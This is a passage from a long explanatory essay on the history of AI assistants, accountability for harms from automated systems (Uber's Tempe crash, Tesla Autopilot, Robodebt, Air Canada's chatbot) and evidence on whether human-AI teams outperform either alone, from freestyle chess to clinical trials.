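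The rule works well only if the probability it uses is accurate. Horvitz first trained LookOut on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If only one in ten of a user's real messages were relevant, a 60% rating from a program trained this way would mean only about a 14% chance of relevance, unless somebody corrected for the difference. LookOut kept learning from each user's email, which should have reduced this error. Horvitz did not report testing whether LookOut helped people arrange meetings better.

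The rule also doesn't settle whose costs to count. Horvitz meant the user's, and LookOut let her change its default values. But if an assistant wrongly invites twelve colleagues to a meeting, it wastes their time too, and the formula doesn't include their costs. The company that makes the assistant also has interests. Suppose it earns 1 every time the assistant acts, wanted or not, and adds this to the values in the table. Then b becomes 3, c becomes 2, and the threshold for acting without asking first falls from 60% to 40%. The user would get more unwanted help and have no easy way to find out why.

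The rule also doesn't establish who is responsible for a mistake. If an assistant acts when the probability is 70%, three in ten of those actions will be unwanted even when it works as designed. This hardly matters if the user can delete an unwanted appointment, but if the assistant has spent her money, she will want it back, and the company could truthfully tell her that the program followed its rule. A designer can make such mistakes rarer by setting c very high, but someone still has to bear the losses from those that remain. Despite these gaps, Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, still presented the rule in 2026 as the foundation for software that acts without being asked.

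### CALO, an assistant that could explain itself

In 2003 DARPA, the US military research agency, hired SRI International to build an assistant that could learn. SRI was formerly the Stanford Research Institute, where Engelbart had worked. The project was called CALO, for Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes. SRI's *Artificial intelligence* describes it as a five-year, $150 million project with more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions.

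DARPA wanted to help military commanders and their staff manage information. Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010) explains why the researchers built an office assistant instead. They came from many universities and had little in common, but they all knew how offices work, so they could use the program themselves. Bill Mark, who led the project, thought that entering all the necessary knowledge by hand was an enormous burden, and that the knowledge would never stay current unless the program could learn. DEC had the same problem with XCON.

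CALO had to learn from its user's actions as it worked. If a colleague dropped out of a meeting, it could use what it knew about each person's role to judge whether to cancel, then find a new time and book a room. It could also collect the documents for the meeting and list the tasks people agreed on. The researchers gave it a yearly exam on what it had learned. HuffPost calls the project a scientific triumph but gives no exam scores, and says CALO was still too rough for ordinary offices.

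The researchers also tried to make CALO explain its actions. *Explaining Task Processing in Cognitive Assistants That Learn*, by McGuinness, Glass and colleagues, uses the example of an assistant buying a laptop. It has to get three quotes, have a form signed and send the order to the purchasing department. The user can ask why it is doing any of these things, much as a doctor could type WHY to MYCIN. To justify a step, the system shows that it serves a goal the user already accepts, that the conditions for starting it were met, and that it isn't finished yet. The user can also ask where the information came from and who wrote the procedure, or whether the program learned it.

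McGuinness and colleagues interviewed ten people at SRI who had used CALO for about two weeks. Most were wary of results they couldn't see the reasons for, and checked them even when they looked reasonable. Many wanted to know the sources, and said they could then trust the results with little or no further checking. In *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008) concluded that explanations could address most of the concerns CALO's test users had raised.

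Like Teach and Shortliffe's survey of doctors, the CALO study shows what users wanted, not whether explanations would make their trust more accurate. The comment about sources is a little worrying, because a program can take correct information from a good source and still draw the wrong conclusion, and a user who stops checking once she has seen the source will miss the error. To find out whether explanations helped, the researchers would have had to put errors into CALO's work and see whether people with explanations caught more of them.

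### What Siri left out

SRI was also studying why people used the internet so little on their phones, and had concluded that phone services were too hard to use. It combined this work with the idea of an office assistant and in 2007 set up a company called Siri. Siri released an iPhone app in February 2010, and Apple bought the company that April.

The app turned the user's speech into text and then looked for things it had a model of, such as films or restaurants. "Thriller" is a kind of film, so a request containing that word was probably about which films were showing. The app then chose the most likely action and collected what it needed from up to 42 web services. Its founders called it a "do engine" because it could book a table or call a taxi, whereas a search engine would only return links.

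This app already lacked much of what CALO could do. Norman Winarsky of SRI told Xconomy that the technology licensed to Siri was only a small part of what CALO had produced. The founders planned to add CALO's ability to learn but had not done so when they sold the company. HuffPost's long account of Siri's features includes nothing like CALO's answers to "why" questions.

Apple removed more functions by disconnecting most of the outside services, though the version it launched in October 2011 could speak, worked in several languages and could serve millions of people. Restaurant booking didn't return until 2012. People in the industry told HuffPost that a company of Apple's size found it much harder than a start-up to make deals with dozens of partners. An assistant with fewer functions also has fewer ways to do harm, such as buying the wrong tickets.

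Apple dropped a screen of sample questions, a smaller change that probably did more damage to calibrated trust. The original app had displayed the screen each time someone used it, so people could see roughly what it could answer. Apple advertised Siri with the slogan "Your wish is its command". In December 2012 the investment bank Piper Jaffray found that Siri understood 91% of queries but answered only 77% correctly. So for about one query in seven, Siri presumably understood the question but got the answer wrong. In those cases, a user who saw that Siri had understood her words would have had some reason to trust a wrong answer.

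The start-up had also taken a commission when people bought something through the app, so it had a financial reason to suggest purchases. HuffPost asked whether an assistant from Google would steer a man with a heart condition away from a steakhouse that advertised heavily. Horvitz's formula could keep the assistant from suggesting the steakhouse, but only if the company gave full weight to the man's health and left out its own income.

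### Ahuja's essay and the hidden worker

Piyush Ahuja wrote "Man and Machine" in 2013, while finishing a degree in mathematics and computing at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi. The short essay has no new data, but it brings together an argument that other critics had mostly made in parts. Ahuja argues that funding, reputation and commerce steered researchers towards programs that do one narrow job. He borrows Minsky's phrase "the entrepreneur bug" for young scientists' habit of taking out patents and starting companies instead of working on basic questions. In his account, their products seem to work like a human expert or assistant, but without human prejudice. Users can't see the selected data and design choices behind the answers, so they can't judge the risks or tell whether a program serves them or some purpose its programmers built in.

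Siri fits the argument about commerce well, since each step towards the market made it narrower and its limits harder to see. CALO fits the argument about funding badly. The US military funded CALO, which people involved called the largest AI project in history, and the project brought together branches of the field that had worked apart for decades. The funding had a practical purpose, but the narrowing came later.

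Ahuja proposes two remedies. The first is a sociological view of intelligence, under which designers would judge a system by how well it handles social situations. The second is cooperation between people and machines, and he cites its successes in chess and in working out protein shapes. He expects cooperation to make the "black box" transparent.

Designing a system to cooperate with people doesn't necessarily make it transparent. Siri's users directed every task themselves and still couldn't see how it reached an answer. A chess player can work with a program for years, and learn when to rely on it, without knowing how it chooses its moves. The sociological view might lead designers to study users more closely and build assistants that fit better into their lives. But people confided in ELIZA, which understood nothing, because it behaved enough like a therapist, so a more polite assistant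 could easily make its limits harder to notice. A fully automatic system can be quite open if its maker publishes its rules and test results.

Cooperation can help a little, because someone who does part of the work needs to see some of the machine's results along the way. This gives her a chance to notice mistakes, as AIDA's users did in the blood bank. But the designers still decide how much she sees. CALO could explain its actions because researchers had built a separate system to do this, and a company can leave such a system out of a cooperative product as easily as out of an automatic one.

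Ahuja presents Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a partial use of cooperation between people and machines. The service, which opened in 2005, is an online marketplace where programmers pay people to do small tasks that computers do badly, such as recognising faces. Amazon called this "artificial artificial intelligence" and named the service after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a man hidden inside. People and machines do share the work, but the example counts against Ahuja because the human part is hidden.

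Suppose a company advertises an app that reads photographs of receipts and fills in an expenses form. When the software can't read a receipt, the app sends the picture to a worker on Mechanical Turk, who types in the amount for a few cents. The customer thinks a computer read it, so she doesn't know that a stranger has seen where she had dinner, and she will blame the software if the amount is wrong. The worker may not know what the number is for, and he can't ask her about a smudged figure. Like the people in Licklider's semi-automatic systems, he is there to do what the machine can't. To make the arrangement visible, the company would have to tell its customers that people read some of the receipts, but it wouldn't have to change how people and machines divide the work.

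## 1996 to today: Who answers when an automated system does harm

When a hidden worker's typing error costs a customer a few dollars, the customer may blame the software. In a 1996 essay, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that people were becoming just as confused about who was responsible for serious harms. Companies and governments were giving computers work that people in responsible positions used to do, and when something went wrong, often nobody answered for it.

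### Four barriers to accountability

Nissenbaum borrowed her idea of blame from another philosopher, Joel Feinberg. A person is to blame for a harm if she helped to cause it and did something wrong in the process, such as being careless. Nissenbaum thought that four barriers kept such people from having to answer for what they had done:

- Many hands: teams of programmers build software out of parts that other companies wrote, and it runs on hardware from yet another company. The person whose work led most directly to an accident may not have made the decision that mattered.
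- Bugs: programmers treat errors as inevitable in any large program, so an error starts to look like bad weather rather than somebody's mistake.
- Blaming the computer: once people have one explanation for a harm, they tend to stop looking for others. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting.
- Ownership without liability: companies claim strong property rights in their software, while their licences deny responsibility for what it does.

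Nissenbaum later returned to the subject with three colleagues in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which argues that machine learning has raised the barriers to accountability. Developers now build on models that other companies trained, and many people worked on those models too. Errors are also easier to excuse. Suppose that a program for finding tumours is 94% accurate and misses one. Its developers can call the miss unavoidable. If the patient objects that the program makes too many errors, the developers can reply that it is performing as promised, without saying who decided that 94% was good enough.

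Companies can blame the user as well as the computer. Cooper and colleagues describe this as treating "the human user as scapegoat" and cite Tesla's response to accidents involving its Autopilot system as an example.

As one remedy, Cooper and colleagues suggest imposing strict liability on whoever is best placed to prevent a harm, so that victims get money without a long search for who, among the many people involved, was at fault. They also want permanent institutions that can demand answers, because compensation would not necessarily come with an explanation. They borrow the political scientist Mark Bovens's idea that accountability needs a "forum", such as a court or an oversight committee, that can question an explanation and perhaps impose a penalty.

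### The responsibility gap

Nissenbaum's barriers hide the people who are at fault. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that when a machine learns, there may be nobody at fault.

He started from the principle that a person is responsible only for what she can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose what to do. Someone who burns down her house with a candle is responsible, because everybody knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A device's instructions, written or not, let the user know what to expect and so transfer control from the manufacturer to her.

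A machine that keeps learning after it is sold no longer behaves as its instructions describe. Matthias imagined a lift (elevator) system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody in the building set the lifts to do this. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually make overall waiting times as short as possible, but it could not have predicted this wait, because the program had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such a machine to deserve the blame for them, and he called this the responsibility gap.

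Matthias argued that the obvious solution, having a person check the machine, is often impossible. One of his examples was a program that looks for lung cancer cells in clinics without an experienced pathologist. If every clinic had an expert to check the results, he wrote, nobody would need the program. This goes too far, since an expert might work faster or better with it, but he was right about clinics that have no expert. He also thought, as Bainbridge had, that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do or acts too fast for them.

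Yasseri and colleagues give the usual reply, that the people who choose to use a machine remain responsible for it. These people don't have to predict each mistake to be responsible for the risk. A dog's owner can't predict when it will bite, but she knows that dogs sometimes bite, and in many places the law makes her pay even if her dog has never bitten anyone before. The lift manufacturer knew that its system would make errors while learning, and it could have added a fixed rule that no one waits more than five minutes, whatever the system had learned.

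Matthias allows in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning. He calls that "a different point", but it is arguably the main one.

The reply is weaker when a machine does a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect. The manufacturer might still have to pay, but it would be hard to say that anyone there had behaved badly. People would disagree about whether to call that a gap in responsibility or an accident.

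### Designing for control

A company can also try to prevent the gap by building the machine differently. People worried about autonomous weapons had called for "meaningful human control" over them without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, and intended them to apply to civilian machines such as self-driving cars as well.

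The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The engineers of a self-driving car presumably want it to stop for anyone in the road. If its software is designed to handle pedestrians only at marked crossings, the car fails this condition, even if it drives well otherwise.

Under the tracing condition, what the system does must always be traceable to at least one person who helps design or operate it. That person must understand what the system can do, and that others may fairly hold her responsible for what it does. She doesn't have to be at the controls. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink beforehand. An engineer can likewise be responsible for a choice she made months before an accident.

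On this account, putting a person next to the machine is not enough. If she can press a stop button but can't tell when to press it, she is in much the same position as the user in Woods's double-bind, who is responsible for a decision but has no real authority over it. But someone has to enforce the conditions, since a company could name a junior employee as the responsible person and give her a short course. A system under human control can also serve a bad purpose.

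### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure over which she had little control. This protects the technology, much as the front of a car protects the people inside by crumpling in a crash.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble and had kept the reactor running. The presidential commission criticised the control room and the management, but also wrote that the accident would have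 been a minor incident without human failures. Newspapers mostly reported "human error", meaning the operators' errors rather than the designers'.

Official rules can have the same effect. Elish cites certification standards under which an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover the aircraft, the pilot is officially the only part of the system that has malfunctioned.

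Elish also gives a counterexample, which Nissenbaum had used to illustrate the problem of many hands. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. When a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine could deliver a dose but indicate that it had not, so the technician would give another. People blamed the manufacturer. Investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public, and the technician could not have known that anything was wrong. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly when an accident gets immediate publicity and the operator seems to have had a chance to prevent it. She writes about public perceptions, not legal judgments, and her examples show that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

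### A monitor: Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed her. The only person in the car was Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States but does not decide legal fault, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash.

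| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The software changed its classification several times, between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 seconds | The software predicted a collision with a bicycle, but delayed braking for one second |
| 0.2 seconds | A warning sounded and the car began to slow down |
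| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel |

Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it also discarded her previous positions, so it could not work out where she was going. Uber had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking for false alarms. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber's system disabled whenever it was in control. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, and its emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 of them.

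Vasquez could have prevented it too. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second. A driver who took a second and a half to react and then braked hard would have needed roughly 58 metres to stop, or just under three seconds' warning. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It said the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone.

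The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The company had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and it rarely checked the recordings that would have shown its drivers looking at their phones. Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did were further factors.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks for an undisclosed amount. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment. The judge gave her three years' probation.

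Elish first posted her paper in April 2016, two years before the crash, so the crash is a reasonable test of her idea. Much of what happened fits it. Within days, the Tempe police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that he might pursue charges against the driver. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. She did have more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, because she had a brake pedal and enough time to use it. It was fair to blame her for looking at her phone, but it is harder to justify treating her as the only criminal suspect in a crash that Uber could have prevented by keeping the second crew member, leaving the Volvo's automatic braking on or watching its own recordings.

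### A shared task: Key Largo, 2019

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to keep paying attention. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction where it should have stopped and hit a parked car at about 60 miles an hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked car, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who was with her.

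McGee could have prevented the crash by watching the road. He also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. Tesla argued that he alone was responsible. McGee told the court that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected it to brake if something was in front of the car.

Tesla could have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads like this one, for which it had not designed the system. The NTSB had recommended such a restriction in 2017, after an earlier fatal crash. Elish quotes a 2015 warning from Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel, although the company emphasised the car's autonomy at other times. Such a warning gives instructions, but it also makes drivers easier to blame later.

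In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, with Tesla's share about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million, though the jury put most of the fault on the driver. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum.

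Tesla owed only its own share of the compensation, so each percentage point of fault that the jury assigned to McGee saved the company $1.29 million. This gives a manufacturer a financial reason to keep a driver formally in charge, whether or not the driver can do the job well. The punitive damages work against that incentive, but a jury awards them only if it finds the company's conduct especially bad.

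The victims' lawyers also had trouble getting evidence. Tesla said it could not find some of the crash data, and an expert working for the victims recovered it from the car's computer. Without that data, the jury would have had to rely more on the driver's account.

In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal, so the amount it finally pays could be different.

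### No person: Robodebt

From 2015 the Australian government tried to recover welfare payments through an automated scheme that became notorious as Robodebt. The system compared the annual income people had declared for tax with the income they had reported to the welfare agency every two weeks. If the figures did not match and the person did not supply other evidence, the system spread the annual income evenly over 26 two-week periods and calculated a debt.

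Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income while claiming. The system would average her earnings over the whole year, to A$500 a fortnight, and demand that she repay some of her benefits. By law, her entitlement depended on what she had actually earned in each fortnight, so the average could not prove that she owed anything.

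Staff had previously done much of the checking, for example by contacting employers. After the government automated the process in 2016, the agency could demand money without an official properly reviewing the case and perhaps noticing a mistake. Catching mistakes was left to the people on low incomes who were harmed by them. They had to find payslips, sometimes years old, to show that they owed nothing.

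Matthias's responsibility gap doesn't explain Robodebt, because the system learned nothing and did what officials had designed it to do. Many people in government could have stopped it. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the averaging might be unlawful. From 2017, tribunal members ruled against it in individual cases. The government did not appeal, so the rulings attracted little attention and did not bind it in other cases. It did not concede in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful until November 2019.

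A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to demand documents and question witnesses, reported in July 2023. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She criticised several former ministers and senior officials by name and, in a sealed chapter, referred some people for further investigation. A later inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct. The national anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it, but decided in 2025 to do so.

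The government repaid about A$750 million and cancelled other debts. It also paid A$112 million in compensation, an average of less than A$300 per person, under a settlement that a court approved in 2021. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. Taxpayers bore the cost of these decisions by ministers and officials.

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$812.

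### Did having a person there make responsibility clearer?

In Tempe and Key Largo, the drivers were easy to blame, and both deserved some of the blame. But their presence also made responsibility less clear, because it drew attention away from what the companies could have done. The NTSB took 20 months to set out Uber's part in Herzberg's death, and more than six years passed before a jury decided on Tesla's part in the Key Largo crash.

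Removing the person did not reliably make it clearer who was responsible. It did in the Air Canada case, where the passenger had dealt with only one company and could show the tribunal what its chatbot had told him. But Robodebt's victims faced a government whose departments held the legal advice and could each rely on another to have checked it. It took a Royal Commission to find out who had known what. Access to the records seems to have mattered at least as much as whether a person was involved.

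These four cases were chosen for contrast, so they cannot show how often a person's involvement clarifies responsibility or blurs it. They come from three countries with different laws, and all reached a court, a tribunal or an official inquiry. A driver who accepts all the blame, or a welfare recipient who pays a debt she does not owe, may never appear in such records. To estimate how often a person's involvement has each effect, researchers would need a representative sample of accidents and errors, including those that nobody disputed, and would have to investigate what the operator, the manufacturer and the organisation using the system could each have done.

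## 2005 to today: Do people and machines together outperform either alone?

A company may keep a person beside a machine so that somebody can answer for its errors. Advocates of cooperation usually make the more attractive argument that the two together will do better work than either could alone. For years, their favourite examples were a chess tournament in 2005 and work in 2011 on a protein from a monkey virus.

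### Two amateurs and three computers

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. Kasparov then proposed "advanced chess", in which each player may consult a computer during the game. In the first such match, in June 1998, he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Six games is a small sample, but the computers seem to have removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

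In freestyle chess, any number of people and computers can play as a team. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won that year's tournament using three ordinary computers and four chess programs. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had computers and a strong human colleague, by 2½ to 1½. The amateurs were rated 1685 and 1398, and some grandmasters in the event were rated about 1,000 points higher. By the usual rating formula, a player with that advantage should score more than 99% against them in ordinary chess. Some people suspected Kasparov of helping them, which he denied.

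Kasparov, quoted in Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010), thought the amateurs had won through their skill at "coaching" their computers to look very deeply into positions. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer alone, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

The tournament is very good evidence of augmentation, since two club players would have had almost no chance against grandmasters without computers. It is weaker evidence of synergy. The final lasted only four games, and an entry that used Hydra, a chess supercomputer, won the next tournament in the series. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Regan (2013) compared 850 performances by freestyle teams from 2005 to 2008 with 849 by computers playing alone, using a newer program to judge the moves. The teams gave 85 of the 100 performances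 that most often matched the newer program's choices, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'. So even in the best years of freestyle chess, it was unclear whether the teams played better than the best programs.

### What a person adds to a chess program now

In a 2017 freestyle tournament, a program came first and the best team with a person in it came third. People lasted a little longer in correspondence chess, where players can spend days on a move and are allowed to use programs.

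*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes what Jon Edwards, an American who won the world correspondence championship that ended in 2022, could still contribute when playing with computers. In a 2017 game he played a new move that seemed at first to lose a piece. Programs that looked only a few moves ahead missed its strength, but Edwards thought of it, checked it with a computer and won. Within a few years, programs that evaluate positions with neural networks had become so strong that he thought people's main remaining hope was a plan too long for the programs to foresee. He tried one in the championship, and it took him 37 moves to force his opponent to advance one pawn. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so the rules would have allowed a draw before he finished.

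Edwards won the title with two wins and 14 draws. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one win came from what must have been a clerical error by his opponent, and the other was against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Only one of the other 120 games in the final ended in an ordinary win. Ten players shared the title in the next championship, which ended in 2025.

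People may still add something, despite the draws. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a better player can't beat an opponent who makes no mistakes. A fairer test would match a person and a program against the same program alone, starting from the unbalanced positions that organisers of computer tournaments use to avoid draws. But whatever people still add must be small if it rarely decides a game, and they can also make the result worse, as the clerical error did.

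### The monkey virus and AlphaFold

In 2008, researchers at the University of Washington released Foldit, an online game in which players try to find the shape a protein folds into. A protein is a chain of chemical units, which players pull and twist on the screen. Proteins usually settle into a shape with low energy, so the score depends on the shape's energy, which a program called Rosetta calculates.

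In 2011 Firas Khatib and colleagues reported that Foldit players had helped solve the structure of an enzyme from a virus that causes an AIDS-like disease in monkeys. Researchers had X-ray measurements of the enzyme but had been unable to interpret them for more than ten years because they lacked a fairly accurate model to start from. The players had three weeks, and members of one team improved each other's models until one was good enough for the researchers to work out the rest.

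A less famous result from 2010 is better evidence of synergy than the story of the virus, because it includes a comparison with the machine alone. Seth Cooper and colleagues compared the players' best-scoring solutions with Rosetta's on ten proteins whose structures were not yet public. The sample was small, but the players did better on five, about equally well on three and worse on two.

In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a contest in which researchers predict protein structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. Its typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best entry's was 2.8. By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Biologists can now look up a prediction for most problems of the kind Foldit players used to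 solve, and nobody needs to adjust it by hand.

Biology still needed people after AlphaFold. DeepMind trained it on structures that experimenters had spent decades working out, and its predictions are less reliable for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. Foldit's players moved on to designing new proteins. In 2019 researchers reported that they had made 146 of the players' designs in the laboratory, 56 of which folded into stable shapes. Players could later use AlphaFold within the game to check whether a design was likely to fold as they intended.

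Licklider expected people and computers to do the best intellectual work together during an interim of "10 or 500" years. In chess, this period lasted about 19 years, from Kasparov's first advanced match to the tournament in 2017. In predicting protein structures, it lasted about 12, from Foldit's release to AlphaFold. The exact dates are debatable, but both periods are near the short end of his range. They may be unusually short because chess and protein structure prediction have clear measures of success, which make it easy to show that cooperation works but also make it easier to train a machine that works without human help.

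### Why a good machine is hard to help

A person who checks a machine's answers is in much the same position as the user of Woods's imaginary consultant program. As the machine improves, she has fewer errors to correct and more right answers that she might change to wrong ones. Suppose she corrects 40% of the machine's errors. The last column shows how rarely she must change a right answer to a wrong one for the pair to beat the machine alone.

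| Machine's accuracy | Errors in 10,000 cases | Errors she corrects | Limit on the share of right answers she spoils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3,000 | 1,200 | 17.1% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 400 | 4.4% |
| 99% | 100 | 40 | 0.4% |

With a machine that is 99% accurate, she lowers the overall accuracy if she wrongly overrides more than about one right answer in 250. She could intervene only when she was very sure, but then she would probably correct fewer errors too. She also might not keep correcting 40% of the errors, since the ones a very good machine still makes may be in cases that people also find hard.

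*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people and an AI together outperformed either alone on one task but not on another. The AI was 73% accurate on both tasks, and people used the same kind of screen for each.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
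| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the bird task, the AI made 27 errors in every 100 cases. People and the AI together were 17 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, so people must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. In the hotel review task, people and the AI together were four points less accurate than the AI alone. If people corrected 40% of the AI's errors there, they must also have changed about 20% of its right answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when to trust the AI. People judging hotel reviews did only slightly better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI.

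### What hundreds of experiments found

The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They compared the results using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, the pair did better than the person alone by 0.64 (augmentation) but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23, so they found no synergy.

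Human–AI pairs did worse than the better performer alone by 0.27 when people chose between fixed options, such as diagnoses, but better by 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often includes routine parts that an AI can fill in while the person supplies the idea.

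The result also depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the person was better, the pair beat both by 0.46, as with the birds, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54. AI programs have improved a great deal since 2023, so more tasks probably now fall into the second group.

Comparing the pair with "the better of the two" is slightly unfair, because the researchers learn which was better from the same experiment, and some of the winner's lead may be luck. An employer also has to choose before seeing the results. Still, luck is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.54.

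A more serious limitation is that in more than 95% of these systems, the AI gave its output and the person then made the final decision. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those three showed a small average gain, but the estimate is far too uncertain to rely on. The review therefore provides strong evidence against one common way of cooperating and much less evidence about the others.

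Language models have since replaced many of the programs in those experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. From 420 papers, they again found that the pair beat the person alone, by 0.53, and fell short of the better of the two working alone, this time by 0.35. Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. The two reviews cover different experiments and the uncertainty ranges of their estimates overlap, so the results don't show that cooperation is getting worse.

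Their update also found better results, in both augmentation and synergy, when people and AI divided the work. The researchers call this finding exploratory. They tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so they may have missed errors the AI agents made.

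Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the update, less than 9%, included the AI working alone. The other comparisons can show that an AI helps people, but not whether it would have done better without them.

### Doctors who had the right answer available

Medicine has some of the best experiments that include all three scores. In a 2023 working paper, the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues reported an experiment in which about 180 radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's medical history.

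Agarwal and colleagues found that an AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists they studied, but that seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average. Diagnoses improved when the AI's prediction was confident and got worse when it was uncertain. Seeing the patient's medical history, which the AI did not have, did improve diagnoses. They also found that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion, and treated the two as independent evidence although both came from the same image. If the same shadow misleads a radiologist and the AI, their agreement should not make her much more confident.

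This failure differs from automation bias, and telling these radiologists to be more sceptical would have made the first problem worse. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, unless someone could correct these mistakes in judgement, it would be best to give cases to either a radiologist or the AI, and only rarely to both.

Trials with language models have produced a similar pattern. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose written cases with either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. A second trial, published in 2025, tested 92 physicians on managing patients, such as choosing tests and treatments. Also in 2025, Selin Everett and colleagues tested a version of GPT they had set up to work with clinicians. The program and the clinician each made a diagnosis, and the program then described where they agreed and disagreed.

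| Trial | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, management | 36% | 43% | 44% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |

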